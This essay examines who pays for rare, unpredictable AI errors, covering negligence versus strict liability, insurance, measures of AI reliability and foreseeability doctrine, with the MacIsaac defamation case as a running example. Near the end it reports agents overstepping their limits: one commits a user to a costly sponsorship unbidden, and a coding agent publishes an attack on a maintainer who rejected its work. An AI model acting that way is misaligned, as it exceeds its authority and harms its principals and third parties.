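# Liability and Insurance for Rare, Unpredictable AI Errors

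## Rare AI errors and the rules on who pays for accidents

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a wrong output that harms someone's finances, health or reputation, the loss may fall on the developer, the user that relied on the system (such as a hospital or law firm), an insurer, or the person harmed. Courts mostly decide who bears it using rules much older than AI: the law of negligence, the law on defective products, and the insurance contracts that firms buy against claims. These rules are easiest to apply when somebody could have foreseen the harm, which is often not the case with AI. A system may answer thousands of requests correctly and then fail on one that looked like all the others, and an engineer who knows roughly how often it fails may still be unable to predict which answer will be wrong. A random error, in this sense, is a rare, harmful error that nobody could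 have identified before it happened, even if people know how often such errors occur.

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax in Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the well-known fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after a Google search brought up an "AI Overview", the machine-written summary that often appears above the search results. The summary contained false claims that MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring and was on the national sex offender registry. The First Nation apologised publicly. The Canadian Press, in *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), reported MacIsaac's explanation that the material came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*,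 placed that man in Newfoundland.

MacIsaac sued Google for defamation in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, seeking $1.5 million. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* quotes his further arguments that the summary tool had a "defective design" and that Google "knew, or ought to have known" that the tool was imperfect and could return false information. In the claim, MacIsaac also complained that Google had never apologised, although he had told the Canadian Press in December that it had. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reported that a notice filed on July 29 ended the case without giving reasons, before any court had considered these arguments.

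Nothing in the press accounts suggests that anyone at Google or in Sipekne'katik had a reason to single out a search for MacIsaac that week, and he learned of the summary only after he had lost the concert. Google did know in general that its summaries go wrong, since it said in December that it uses cases of misinterpreted web content to improve the system. Two people with the same surname are also an obvious source of mix-ups.

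### What tort law is for

Defamation is part of tort law, which lets a person who is wrongfully injured recover the loss from whoever caused it, even if the two have no contract. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of tort law, gives the examples of a pedestrian hit by a driver, a neighbour of a polluting factory and a patient who reacts badly to a drug. The money the injurer must pay is called damages.

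Lawyers usually give tort law two purposes, compensating victims and deterring carelessness through the prospect of having to pay damages. Economists emphasize deterrence because ordinary accident insurance can compensate victims far more cheaply. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, cites estimates that for every dollar a victim receives, the legal system consumes a dollar or more in lawyers' fees, litigants' time and other costs. If compensation were the only aim, Shavell argues, society would do better to drop liability and let people insure themselves, so the justification for liability must rest largely on its making accidents less likely. Those who see tort law as a matter of justice between wrongdoer and victim will not accept this argument, but the economic view has the advantage of providing a testable standard for any liability rule, which is whether it changes what people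 do before an accident.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Tort law has two basic rules for accidents. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if a court finds that he took less than due care, the level of care the law requires. Under strict liability, he pays for the harm he causes however careful he was. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts in the United States keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. The phrase "knew, or ought to have known" in MacIsaac's claim is negligence language, because it refers to what a careful firm would have known.

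Product liability is a separate set of rules for those who make or sell goods. The injured person has to show that a defect in the product caused the harm. For some kinds of defect, the maker pays even if it was careful, as under strict liability, while for others the test is close to the one for negligence. MacIsaac's phrase "defective design" comes from this area of law.

The economic reason for treating products separately is that a firm's customers, unlike a driver's victims, deal with the firm and can refuse to buy. Shavell points out that if customers knew exactly how risky each product was, they would pay less for the dangerous ones, and manufacturers would have a proper incentive to make them safe even without liability. Liability becomes useful where customers do not know the risk. It also matters for people who are not customers, such as MacIsaac. He lost his concert because of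 a summary he had neither bought nor consulted, so he could not have put pressure on Google through any choice in the market.

### The cost of care and the cost of accidents

The standard economic account of these rules begins from a modest goal. Accidents are costly, but so is preventing them, and a society that spent everything it had on prevention would be worse off than one that put up with a few accidents. The aim is therefore to make the sum of the two costs as small as possible:

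x + p(x)·L

Here x is the injurer's care, measured in money or effort, and p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, which falls as x rises. L is the size of the loss if an accident happens (Shavell writes it as h, for harm). The product p(x)·L is the expected harm, the average loss over many repetitions. The best level of care, x*, minimizes the whole sum.

A hypothetical demolition contractor's work might crack the house next door, causing a $100,000 loss. The contractor can spend nothing on protecting the house, $2,000 on supports, or $4,000 on supports and sensors.

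| Care per job, x | Chance of damage, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)·L | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $2,000 | 5% | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| $4,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $8,000 |

The supports are worth buying, since they cost $2,000 and save $5,000 in expected harm. The sensors cost another $2,000 and save only $1,000. So x* is $2,000, and at that level of care one job in twenty still damages the neighbour's house.

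Both rules lead the contractor to buy the supports and leave out the sensors. Under strict liability, he pays for every cracked house, so he bears the total cost in the last column and picks the lowest figure. Suppose instead that the rule is negligence and the court sets due care at $2,000. If he spends less, he is liable and faces an average cost of $10,000. If he spends $2,000, he owes nothing when a house cracks, so spending more would gain him nothing. Shavell credits the general proof to the economist John Brown, who published it in 1973.

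Strict liability and negligence differ in who pays for the accidents that happen despite due care. One job in twenty still goes wrong after the contractor has taken every precaution that made economic sense. Under strict liability he pays for the damage, and under negligence the neighbour does. A random AI error will usually be this kind of accident if the developer took due care.

The equivalence also depends on people knowing the risks and on courts having enough information. Under strict liability, a court needs to establish only the harm, but under negligence it must also determine how much care the injurer took and how much would have been best, which requires some knowledge of the function p(x). In the pure model, courts never find anyone negligent, because everyone takes due care to avoid liability. Real courts often do, and Shavell gives several reasons: judges wrongly assess the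 care an injurer took or set the standard too high, injurers do not know the standard, and people cannot perfectly control their behaviour at every moment. A firm that fears a mistaken finding of negligence may therefore spend more on care than the risk justifies.

### How much of the activity to undertake

So far the contractor has chosen only how carefully to do each job. He also chooses how many jobs to do, and the two rules affect that choice differently. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) compares the rules by the benefits people get from their activities minus accident losses and the cost of prevention, a broader measure than the cost of a single accident. On this measure, the number of jobs matters as much as the care taken over each.

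Suppose five jobs would bring the contractor $12,000, $8,000, $5,000, $3,000 and $1,000, before he pays for care or damage. Each job done with due care costs society $7,000, of which $2,000 is for supports and $5,000 is expected harm, so only the first two are worth doing. Under strict liability the contractor bears the full $7,000 per job and takes only those two. Under negligence he bears only the $2,000 for supports, because a contractor who takes due care is not liable for cracked houses, so he takes four. The third and fourth jobs together bring in $8,000 but cost society $14,000, which cancels the $6,000 net gain from the first two.

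The best level of activity is the one at which one more repetition adds a benefit of x* + p(x*)·L, where p(x*)·L is the expected harm that remains after due care. Under strict liability, the injurer stops at that level. Under negligence, he continues until one more repetition adds only x*, which is too much activity. The excess activity grows with the remaining expected harm and disappears if due care removes the risk altogether.

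Courts rarely treat doing too much of something as negligent, though in principle they could. Shavell suggests that they would struggle to determine either the right amount of an activity or the actual amount. Negligence has the same weakness with any precaution that a court cannot easily observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. An injurer has no reason under negligence to spend money on a precaution that will never count in his favour, whereas under strict liability he gains from anything that prevents an accident. In the 2008 survey, Shavell says that research and development is also hard to include in a standard of care, which matters for whether a developer will pay to find out when its system fails.

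Victims can often reduce a risk too, but under strict liability a victim who expects full compensation has no financial reason to try. Courts deal with this through the defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing or, in the milder version called comparative negligence, recovers less. With that defence, both sides take proper care. However, no ordinary liability rule makes both sides choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss, and damages only move it from the victim to the injurer. Strict liability is therefore the better rule where controlling the injurer's level of activity matters more than controlling the victim's. MacIsaac's case seems to be such a case, since playing fewer concerts would hardly have protected him.

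### What insurance changes

Most firms that face liability buy liability insurance, under which an insurer agrees to pay the damages that the policyholder owes. The price of the insurance is the premium. The limit is the most that the insurer will pay, and the deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays itself. An exclusion is a clause that removes some kind of loss from the cover. If a firm with a limit of $1 million owes $1.5 million in damages, it has to pay at least $500,000 itself, or the full $1.5 million if the claim falls under an exclusion.

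Whether insurance weakens the deterrent effect of liability depends on whether the insurer, which now pays for the firm's accidents, can observe how careful the firm is. Suppose that the demolition contractor is strictly liable and fully insured, and that the insurer can check whether he uses supports. Leaving aside the insurer's own expenses, it will charge him about $5,000 a job if he uses them and $10,000 if he does not. Supports cost only $2,000, so the difference in premium gives him a reason to use them, just as the threat of a lawsuit would if he were uninsured.

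If the insurer cannot check whether the contractor has bought supports, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured contractor has no reason to buy them. Economists call this moral hazard. The usual remedy is to leave part of the loss with the policyholder, for instance through a deductible. Supports lower the chance of damage by five percentage points, so a contractor who cares only about his average costs will buy them once the deductible exceeds $40,000. But that is a large part of a $100,000 loss, and a cautious firm buys insurance to avoid such a bill. In practice, partial cover therefore tends to produce somewhat less care than is ideal.

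Fears of this kind delayed the sale of liability insurance for decades in many countries, and the Soviet Union did not allow it at all. Shavell still concludes that in the basic models liability insurance does more good than harm, because injurers are better off with it and victims lose nothing so long as they receive full compensation. The argument weakens when the injurer's own assets could not cover the harm. A firm with $1 million in assets that might cause $50 million of harm has too little to lose, with or without a policy, so it will take too little care and engage in too much risky activity.

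### Fewer errors or more predictable ones

The formula x + p(x)·L accounts for the probability of an accident and the size of the loss, but not for whether anyone could tell beforehand which job or answer would go wrong. Suppose two AI systems each make one harmful error in ten thousand uses, with the same average loss. The first fails almost only on a type of request that its users can learn to recognise, while the second can fail on any request. A developer that pays for every error owes the same for both systems, unless users double-check the requests they recognise as risky. If they do, the first system causes fewer accidents, and a developer under strict liability would pay less. Under negligence, a developer that has already met the standard of care owes nothing for either system, so it may gain nothing from finding out where the failures occur. This raises the question of whether the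 rules on liability and insurance reward developers for making errors predictable, or only for making them rare.

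## What makes an error random, and what makes it predictable

People call an AI error unpredictable for at least four reasons, each of which can apply without the others. They may not know how often such errors happen, they may be unable to tell which uses will go wrong, they may never have imagined the kind of harm it caused, or they may find no cause even afterwards.

Suppose a hospital starts using a speech-to-text program with patients who speak a regional dialect. The staff know that it will get dialect words wrong, that a misheard drug name could hurt someone, and that the training data contained too few recordings of the dialect. They don't know how often it makes these mistakes, because nobody has counted them yet.

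Language models that write discharge letters usually pick each word partly at random, choosing likelier words more often. Suppose the developer of one such model has checked a million letters and found a wrong dose in one out of every ten thousand. The developer then knows the error rate, the harm is familiar, and the log records the random choice that produced each wrong digit. But nobody can tell which of tomorrow's letters will contain a wrong dose.

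A photo program that sharpens blurred pictures may always replace illegible writing with plausible letters and digits. Its maker knows how often this happens, on which pictures and why, but may never have imagined that police would read a number plate off a sharpened picture and arrest the wrong driver. A program that looks for skin cancer might miss one tumour in twenty on pictures from a particular camera and almost none on others. Doctors can count those misses and double-check that camera's pictures even if no engineer ever finds the cause.

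The wrong dose in the discharge letter is a random error. The letter-writing model's errors are predictable by rate, since the developer can forecast how many will occur over many uses, but not by case, since no one can tell beforehand which uses are likely to produce an error. The false summary about Ashley MacIsaac also seems to have been random, although the shared surname easily explained it afterwards.

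The difficulty of a task is a rough guide to where human workers will make mistakes, but it is a poorer guide with AI, so somebody has to measure where a system fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of leading systems as "jagged", because systems that answer expert-level science questions can still miscount the objects in a picture.

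### Measuring reliability

Most tests of AI systems report accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures four other properties, taken from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. Consistency means repeated attempts at the same task end the same way. Robustness means performance holds up when the wording, the data format or the tools change. Predictability means the system's stated confidence indicates whether it will succeed. Safety means the harm stays limited when the system fails. Rabanser and colleagues consider a system that fails in expected ways "preferable to one that fails rarely but unpredictably".

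Their measure of outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) · Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ₜ is the share of attempts at task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if the attempts all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Suppose two systems attempt ten tasks five times each, and both succeed in 30 of the 50 attempts. The first always succeeds on the same six tasks and always fails on the other four, so its consistency is 1. The second succeeds on three attempts out of five at every task, which gives (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but only users of the first can learn which four tasks to do themselves.

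For predictability, the researchers had each model rate its confidence in its own work after every task. They then calculated a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of how good probability forecasts are:

P = 1 − (1/T) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the stated confidence on task i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For example, two code-review systems might each get seven reviews out of ten right. The first states 70% confidence in every review. Its squared error is 0.09 on each correct review and 0.49 on each wrong one, an average of 0.21, so it scores 0.79. The second states 95% confidence in its correct reviews and 30% in its wrong ones. Its average squared error is about 0.03, so it scores 0.97.

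A system that reports 70% confidence in every review and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate. Calibration helps users predict how many reviews will be wrong. To predict which ones, they need discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones, and this system has none. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

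Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use tools such as a web browser or a database. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline, and the researchers used the 26 of its 50 tasks in which earlier work had found no mistakes. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made a fifth of the tool calls fail.

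Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, while overall reliability improved a little on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when a question was reworded. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than the older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

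Calibration improved clearly. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Even on the airline tasks, most models' confidence distinguished failures from successes no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, lists AUROC scores between 0.54 and 0.75 for the 15 models and outcome consistency between 0.55 and 0.87. The consistency figures in the team's early preprint no longer hold, because four readers pointed out that its formula wrongly gave a score of zero to any task on which the attempts disagreed. On this evidence, developers have made more progress on making the rate of errors predictable than on making individual errors predictable.

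Rabanser and colleagues argue that these measurements will still be needed as models improve, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and people keep setting them harder ones. They accept that a perfect model would not need them, since a model that never fails is perfectly consistent. A more serious limitation is that the study covers only two sets of tasks, on which even the best models fail often, so it cannot show whether the same patterns hold for errors that happen once in 100,000 uses.

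### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

Newer models still get different results when they repeat the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs of each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. Each of the five models compared had mixed results, passing some runs and failing others, on between 27% and 42% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run, but failed 21 of those at least once in the five runs. These measurements are not very reliable. On another benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had mixed results on 25% of tasks in one round of testing and on 46% in a second round that used some of the same tasks.

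Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided errors into a systematic part and an inconsistent part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question has only bias, while one whose choice keeps changing has mostly variance. Researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and calculated how much of the error was variance. The share was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models. The researchers expect some future AI failures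 to resemble industrial accidents. They tested models from 2025, so the shares may be different today.

An error can be inconsistent and still be partly predictable. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, one model attempted 32 tasks five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and varied on the other 16. Someone who knows which 16 tasks are unstable can double-check the model's work on them, even without knowing which attempt will fail. A systematic error can also be unexpected if nobody has tried the question that triggers it.

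Running the system twice and comparing the answers catches many inconsistent errors but misses systematic ones, because both answers are wrong in the same way. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning on patient records, therefore separates cases in which every attempt gives the right verdict from those in which every attempt gives the same wrong one.

Some errors that look random may have a cause that someone could calculate. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues this about court cases invented by language models. Its example follows *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The paper models a single attention head, the component of a language model that weighs earlier text when the model chooses what comes next. It reduces the text to four types of passage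 (neutral facts, correct law, an unsettled legal question and fabrication), each represented by a short list of numbers. At every step, the simplified model takes a weighted average of the passages so far and adds whichever type matches that average best. Starting from a prompt of four passages, it adds two neutral passages and six of correct law. Fabrication then matches slightly better than correct law, by 0.477 to 0.472, and the model starts adding fabrication.

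Restrepo and colleagues conclude that fabrication is, at least in part, a foreseeable engineering risk. But they call their model an intentional simplification, and they chose its numbers instead of measuring them in a real system. With those numbers, fabrication matches correct law better than correct law matches itself (0.72 against 0.64), so any long enough run of correct passages must end in a fabrication. In their own arithmetic, the unsettled question delays the switch to fabrication, although they blame the question for the switch. Without the two passages that pose the question, the model would start fabricating after two correct passages instead of six.

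Their argument makes it harder for a lawyer to claim that nobody could have imagined that an AI would invent cases. This may matter for foreseeability, the legal test of whether a reasonable person would have anticipated the harm. But the argument does not help the lawyer recognise an invented citation without looking it up.

### How useful a warning can be

A system's stated confidence is the most obvious warning sign, but its quality varies widely. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model attempted 87 open problems in geometric analysis. It gave itself an average 62% chance of success but solved only nine, or 10%. Still, it tended to give higher chances to the problems it solved (AUROC 0.71). Poorly calibrated confidence can therefore still be a useful warning if users look at how the model ranks problems and ignore the percentages.

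Sometimes ranking answers by confidence fails as well. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged the age of a text's author. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on the wrong answers. With some of these models, a firm that sent low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would have sent the ones more likely to be right.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) gives a better idea of what a hospital could expect. When a model assigned its answer a probability of at least 90%, the answer was wrong 1.7% of the time for the best model and 12.8% of the time for the worst. The best model, Jev, gave 877 of its 1,273 answers a probability that high, and 15 of them were wrong. A hospital that accepted those answers without review would still have had to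 review the other 31%.

### Showing that an error is rare

Even the rate of a rare error is expensive to establish. If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, a tester needs enough error-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

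Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no errors in n trials can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, the tester needs about 474,000 trials. Each model made 955 runs in the basic test by Rabanser and colleagues, so even a model with no errors could only have shown a failure rate below about 1 in 320. The trials must also resemble real use, and a developer that changes the model can no longer be sure that the old result applies.

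Researchers have found ways to learn more from fewer trials. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a typical test has hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, rather than waiting for one to appear. They then extended the trend among the ten riskiest queries to estimate the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. Using 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of their forecasts about misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals. A factor of ten is a wide margin for setting an insurance premium, and the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test.

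*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a different shortcut. The researchers altered a model so that harmful answers became common, counted them, and corrected the count for the alteration. For a given request, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, whereas the rule of three would require 30,000 error-free trials to show that the probability was below that level. With either method, the developer must first decide which behaviour to look for, so neither would reveal a kind of harm nobody had imagined.

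### Two dosing assistants

A hypothetical example shows what it is worth to know which cases are likely to go wrong. Suppose hospitals use each of two dosing assistants 1,000,000 times a year to recommend how much of a drug to give, and each harmful error costs $500,000. System A makes 10 errors a year, with no warning sign. System B makes 30, but 27 of them occur in 10,000 uses that the system flags as risky. A pharmacist can check a recommendation for $20 and catch any error.

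| System and checks | Errors that cause harm | Cost of errors | Cost of checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no checks | 10 | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| A, every use checked | 0 | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| B, no checks | 30 | $15 million | $0 | $15 million |
| B, flagged uses checked | 3 | $1.5 million | $200,000 | $1.7 million |

System B errs three times as often as A, in 3 uses per 100,000 rather than 1, yet with the checks it costs about a third as much and harms three patients a year instead of ten. A buyer who compared only the error rates would therefore choose the wrong system. With A, the expected harm is the same $5 on every use, so a $20 check is never worth its cost. With B, the expected harm is $1,350 on a flagged use and about $1.50 on any other, so the pharmacist can spend the $20 only on flagged uses.

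B remains cheaper than A as long as the pharmacists catch at least 21 of the 27 errors in the flagged uses. The result depends more on how few uses B flags. If B had to flag 31% of its uses to capture the same 27 errors, the same share that the hospital relying on Jev would have had to review, the checks would cost $6.2 million and the total would be $7.7 million, more than the cost of A. At $20 a check, B is cheaper only if it flags fewer than 175,000 of its million uses.

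## Foreseeability: when nobody could see the error coming

A patient who received one of System A's ten wrong doses would probably sue the hospital, the developer or both for negligence. Either could reply that nobody could have told this recommendation apart from the million others that year. Whether that defense works depends on what exactly a reasonable person should have been able to foresee.

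### Where foreseeability enters a negligence claim

In the United States, someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by taking less care than the law requires, and that they suffered an injury. They also have to prove that the injury would not have happened without the breach (cause in fact) and that the link between the two is close enough for liability to be fair (proximate cause). *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) reviews how state courts handle these elements and finds that foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate cause.

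The judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and states differ a good deal on how. Courts in Oregon in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable enough. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty, but strong policy reasons can defeat it. New York judges look closely at the facts, including the relationship between the parties and how the risk arose. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally knocked loose a passenger's parcel of fireworks, which fell and exploded, injuring a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen harm to her. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty. These differences matter because a judge who finds no duty can end the case before a jury hears it.

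A jury usually decides whether there was a breach. Jurors weigh how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was against the precautions available, and they should consider only what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable. Abungu takes an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers, although the driver who killed the teenagers owes far more in damages.

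The jury usually decides proximate cause too, by asking whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the conduct careless. A claim can fail on proximate cause because the type of injury was unforeseeable, because the injury happened through a bizarre chain of events, or because the defendant had no reason to think the victim was in danger.

### How broadly to describe the harm

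Nearly any accident becomes unforeseeable if one describes it in enough detail. The standard illustration is *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, a 1949 decision of the Supreme Court of Mississippi. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) recounts that a company had a young man clean its coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat ran out of one machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire* adds that Daniels died and that his family won at trial before the company appealed. The company argued that nobody could have foreseen a burning rat. The court held it liable anyway, because an explosion is the kind of accident that makes it careless to use gasoline near a flame.

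Rane applies this to AI. Developers know that their models sometimes behave erratically, so erratic behaviour is a foreseeable risk, and it should not matter which strange mistake a model makes. The comparison is helpful up to a point, but the company in Mississippi could have taken an obvious precaution. Keeping gasoline away from the heater would have prevented the explosion with or without a rat. In a lawsuit over an AI error, the parties may well agree that errors were bound to happen but disagree about whether any such precaution existed.

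An earlier Mississippi decision, *Gulf Refining Co. v. Williams* (1938), addresses how likely the harm must be. The harm need not be more likely than not, but a remote possibility is not enough. There must be "some real likelihood of some damage", enough to make a prudent person act. System A's error rate of 1 in 100,000 looks like a remote possibility to a pharmacist handling one prescription, but a hospital that relies on the system a million times a year should expect about ten errors.

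The false summary about Ashley MacIsaac shows that whether an error was foreseeable depends heavily on how specifically it is described. Google could hardly have foreseen that its search engine would cause a fiddler to lose a concert in Nova Scotia. It could more easily have foreseen that the summaries would confuse two people with the same surname, and they were almost certain to contain a false statement about somebody at times.

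### Users who cannot tell errors from successes

Selbst (2020) argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that describing the harm broadly may still not help the victim when someone such as a doctor or financial adviser receives a recommendation from an AI system and then decides what to do.

Selbst thinks every theory of negligence holds that a person is negligent only if more care on their part could have prevented the harm. He then distinguishes AI that imitates human abilities from AI that is meant to exceed them. Anyone can look at a picture and check whether a system has correctly labelled the dogs, buses and crosswalks in it. But hospitals want diagnostic tools because the tools find patterns that doctors miss. If such a tool reports a rare disease that the doctor had not considered, the doctor has no principled way of deciding whether to believe it. When a tool recommends a personalised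 treatment, even the outcome may not show whether the recommendation was right, because nobody can know how the patient would have done on a different drug.

A doctor is not negligent for missing an error that no human could detect. The hospital may have been negligent in adopting the AI tool, but that decision will often be reasonable if the tool makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. If a court accepted the decision but still held the doctor liable for missing an undetectable error, it would in effect be imposing strict liability. Selbst concludes that AI may reduce the number of injuries while leaving injured people unable to recover damages in negligence.

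Suppose a hospital's doctors misdiagnose 100 patients a year, 40 of them carelessly, and those 40 win damages. The hospital then adopts a tool that cuts misdiagnoses to 50, none of which anyone could have caught. Half as many patients are harmed, and the number harmed without compensation falls from 60 to 50. But no patient can now win a negligence claim against the hospital. Someone who cares only about preventing accidents would welcome the change. Selbst is explicitly more concerned with redress for injured people.

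Although the rate of AI errors is predictable, he calls them functionally unforeseeable because the user has to act without any idea of whether a particular choice will do harm. He does not claim that they are unforeseeable in the usual legal sense, since patients are still the obvious victims of a bad diagnosis, and a bad diagnosis is still the obvious risk.

The argument therefore stops applying once users learn to recognise risky cases. Selbst's example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model was interpretable, so its developers could see which facts about a patient drove its predictions, and they noticed that it rated people with asthma as low-risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, probably because they seek help early and receive emergency treatment. A doctor who can see that the model is treating asthma as a sign of lower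 risk has a reason to overrule it, and Selbst thinks that failing to do so could amount to malpractice. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known how to interpret the link.

Experience can have the same effect as interpretability. Staff at Duke's hospitals who worked with a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, gradually gained an intuitive sense of how it behaved. Selbst writes that if hospitals catalogue the cases a system gets wrong, that knowledge may become part of the standard of care. So users' best defence is that they didn't know where the system fails, and this defence weakens as they learn.

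### Judging the general kind of harm

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that scholars have overstated the importance of AI's unpredictability. Negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and everyone knows that a diagnostic tool will sometimes be wrong and that a wrong diagnosis can injure a patient. Courts should therefore ask whether it was reasonable to rely on this system for this task with this much supervision. A hospital might be negligent if it picked an unsuitable tool, if its doctors stopped reviewing the results, or if it kept using the tool when it should have stopped.

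Herbosch's disagreement with Selbst is fairly small. Both accept that the category of harm is foreseeable and that, where nobody can check individual outputs, attention has to shift to the decision to use the system. Herbosch adds that the hospital must keep reconsidering that decision, which is an improvement because a system's record can change. But a patient harmed by an undetectable error still recovers nothing from a hospital that chose the system sensibly and kept monitoring it.

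Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, makes a similar case about proximate cause. Lior sees no difficulty with ordinary malfunctions, because they cause the sort of damage people expect. Alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those people gave it, are harder because experts warn that they will happen but cannot say what form they will take. Lior argues that courts should describe the risk broadly, because companies know about the problem and release their systems anyway. Otherwise, companies could use the problem as a reason not to pay. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, also favours a broad reading at this stage of the analysis, so that a developer is liable if it could have anticipated the general risk, even if it could not have anticipated the specific harm.

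It is not clear where such a broad reading would stop. Lior even cites the thought experiment of an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the Earth's resources doing it, as a sign that catastrophic harm is foreseeable. If "AI may do harm" is a sufficient description, foreseeability no longer excludes any claim. The court in the rat case relied on a more specific description. "An explosion from using gasoline near a flame" leaves out the rat, but it is specific enough to show what the company should have done differently. A description of an AI risk ought to meet the same standard.

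Selbst and Herbosch also assume that AI systems perform particular tasks, which is less true now than when they wrote. Both expected foreseeability to become a harder question as systems took on more. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, collects recent incidents involving agents that worked with little supervision. In one, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. In another, a coding agent reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. It is easy to foresee that an agent that negotiates might overspend. Defamation by a coding tool is harder to foresee, although this one's operator had also allowed it to write blog posts.

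### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability because they chose it. They could build decision trees, whose rules people can read, but they prefer large neural networks, which are more accurate and can do more. When they use reinforcement learning, they specify what the system should be rewarded for and let it work out how to earn the reward. Developers decide to accept unpredictability in return for better performance, while other people may suffer the harm.

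Abungu's proposed reform is narrower than this argument might suggest. It addresses only whether developers owe a duty, and only for personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents. Suppose an agent scheduling a hospital's operations moves a heart patient down the list by mistake, and the patient dies. In a state that examines duty closely, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this precise failure, and might win without a trial. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would find a duty as long as the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent caused a personal injury. In states that already presume a duty, only extraordinary reasons, such as national security, could defeat it. The rule excludes purely economic losses, so it would not cover MacIsaac's lost concert.

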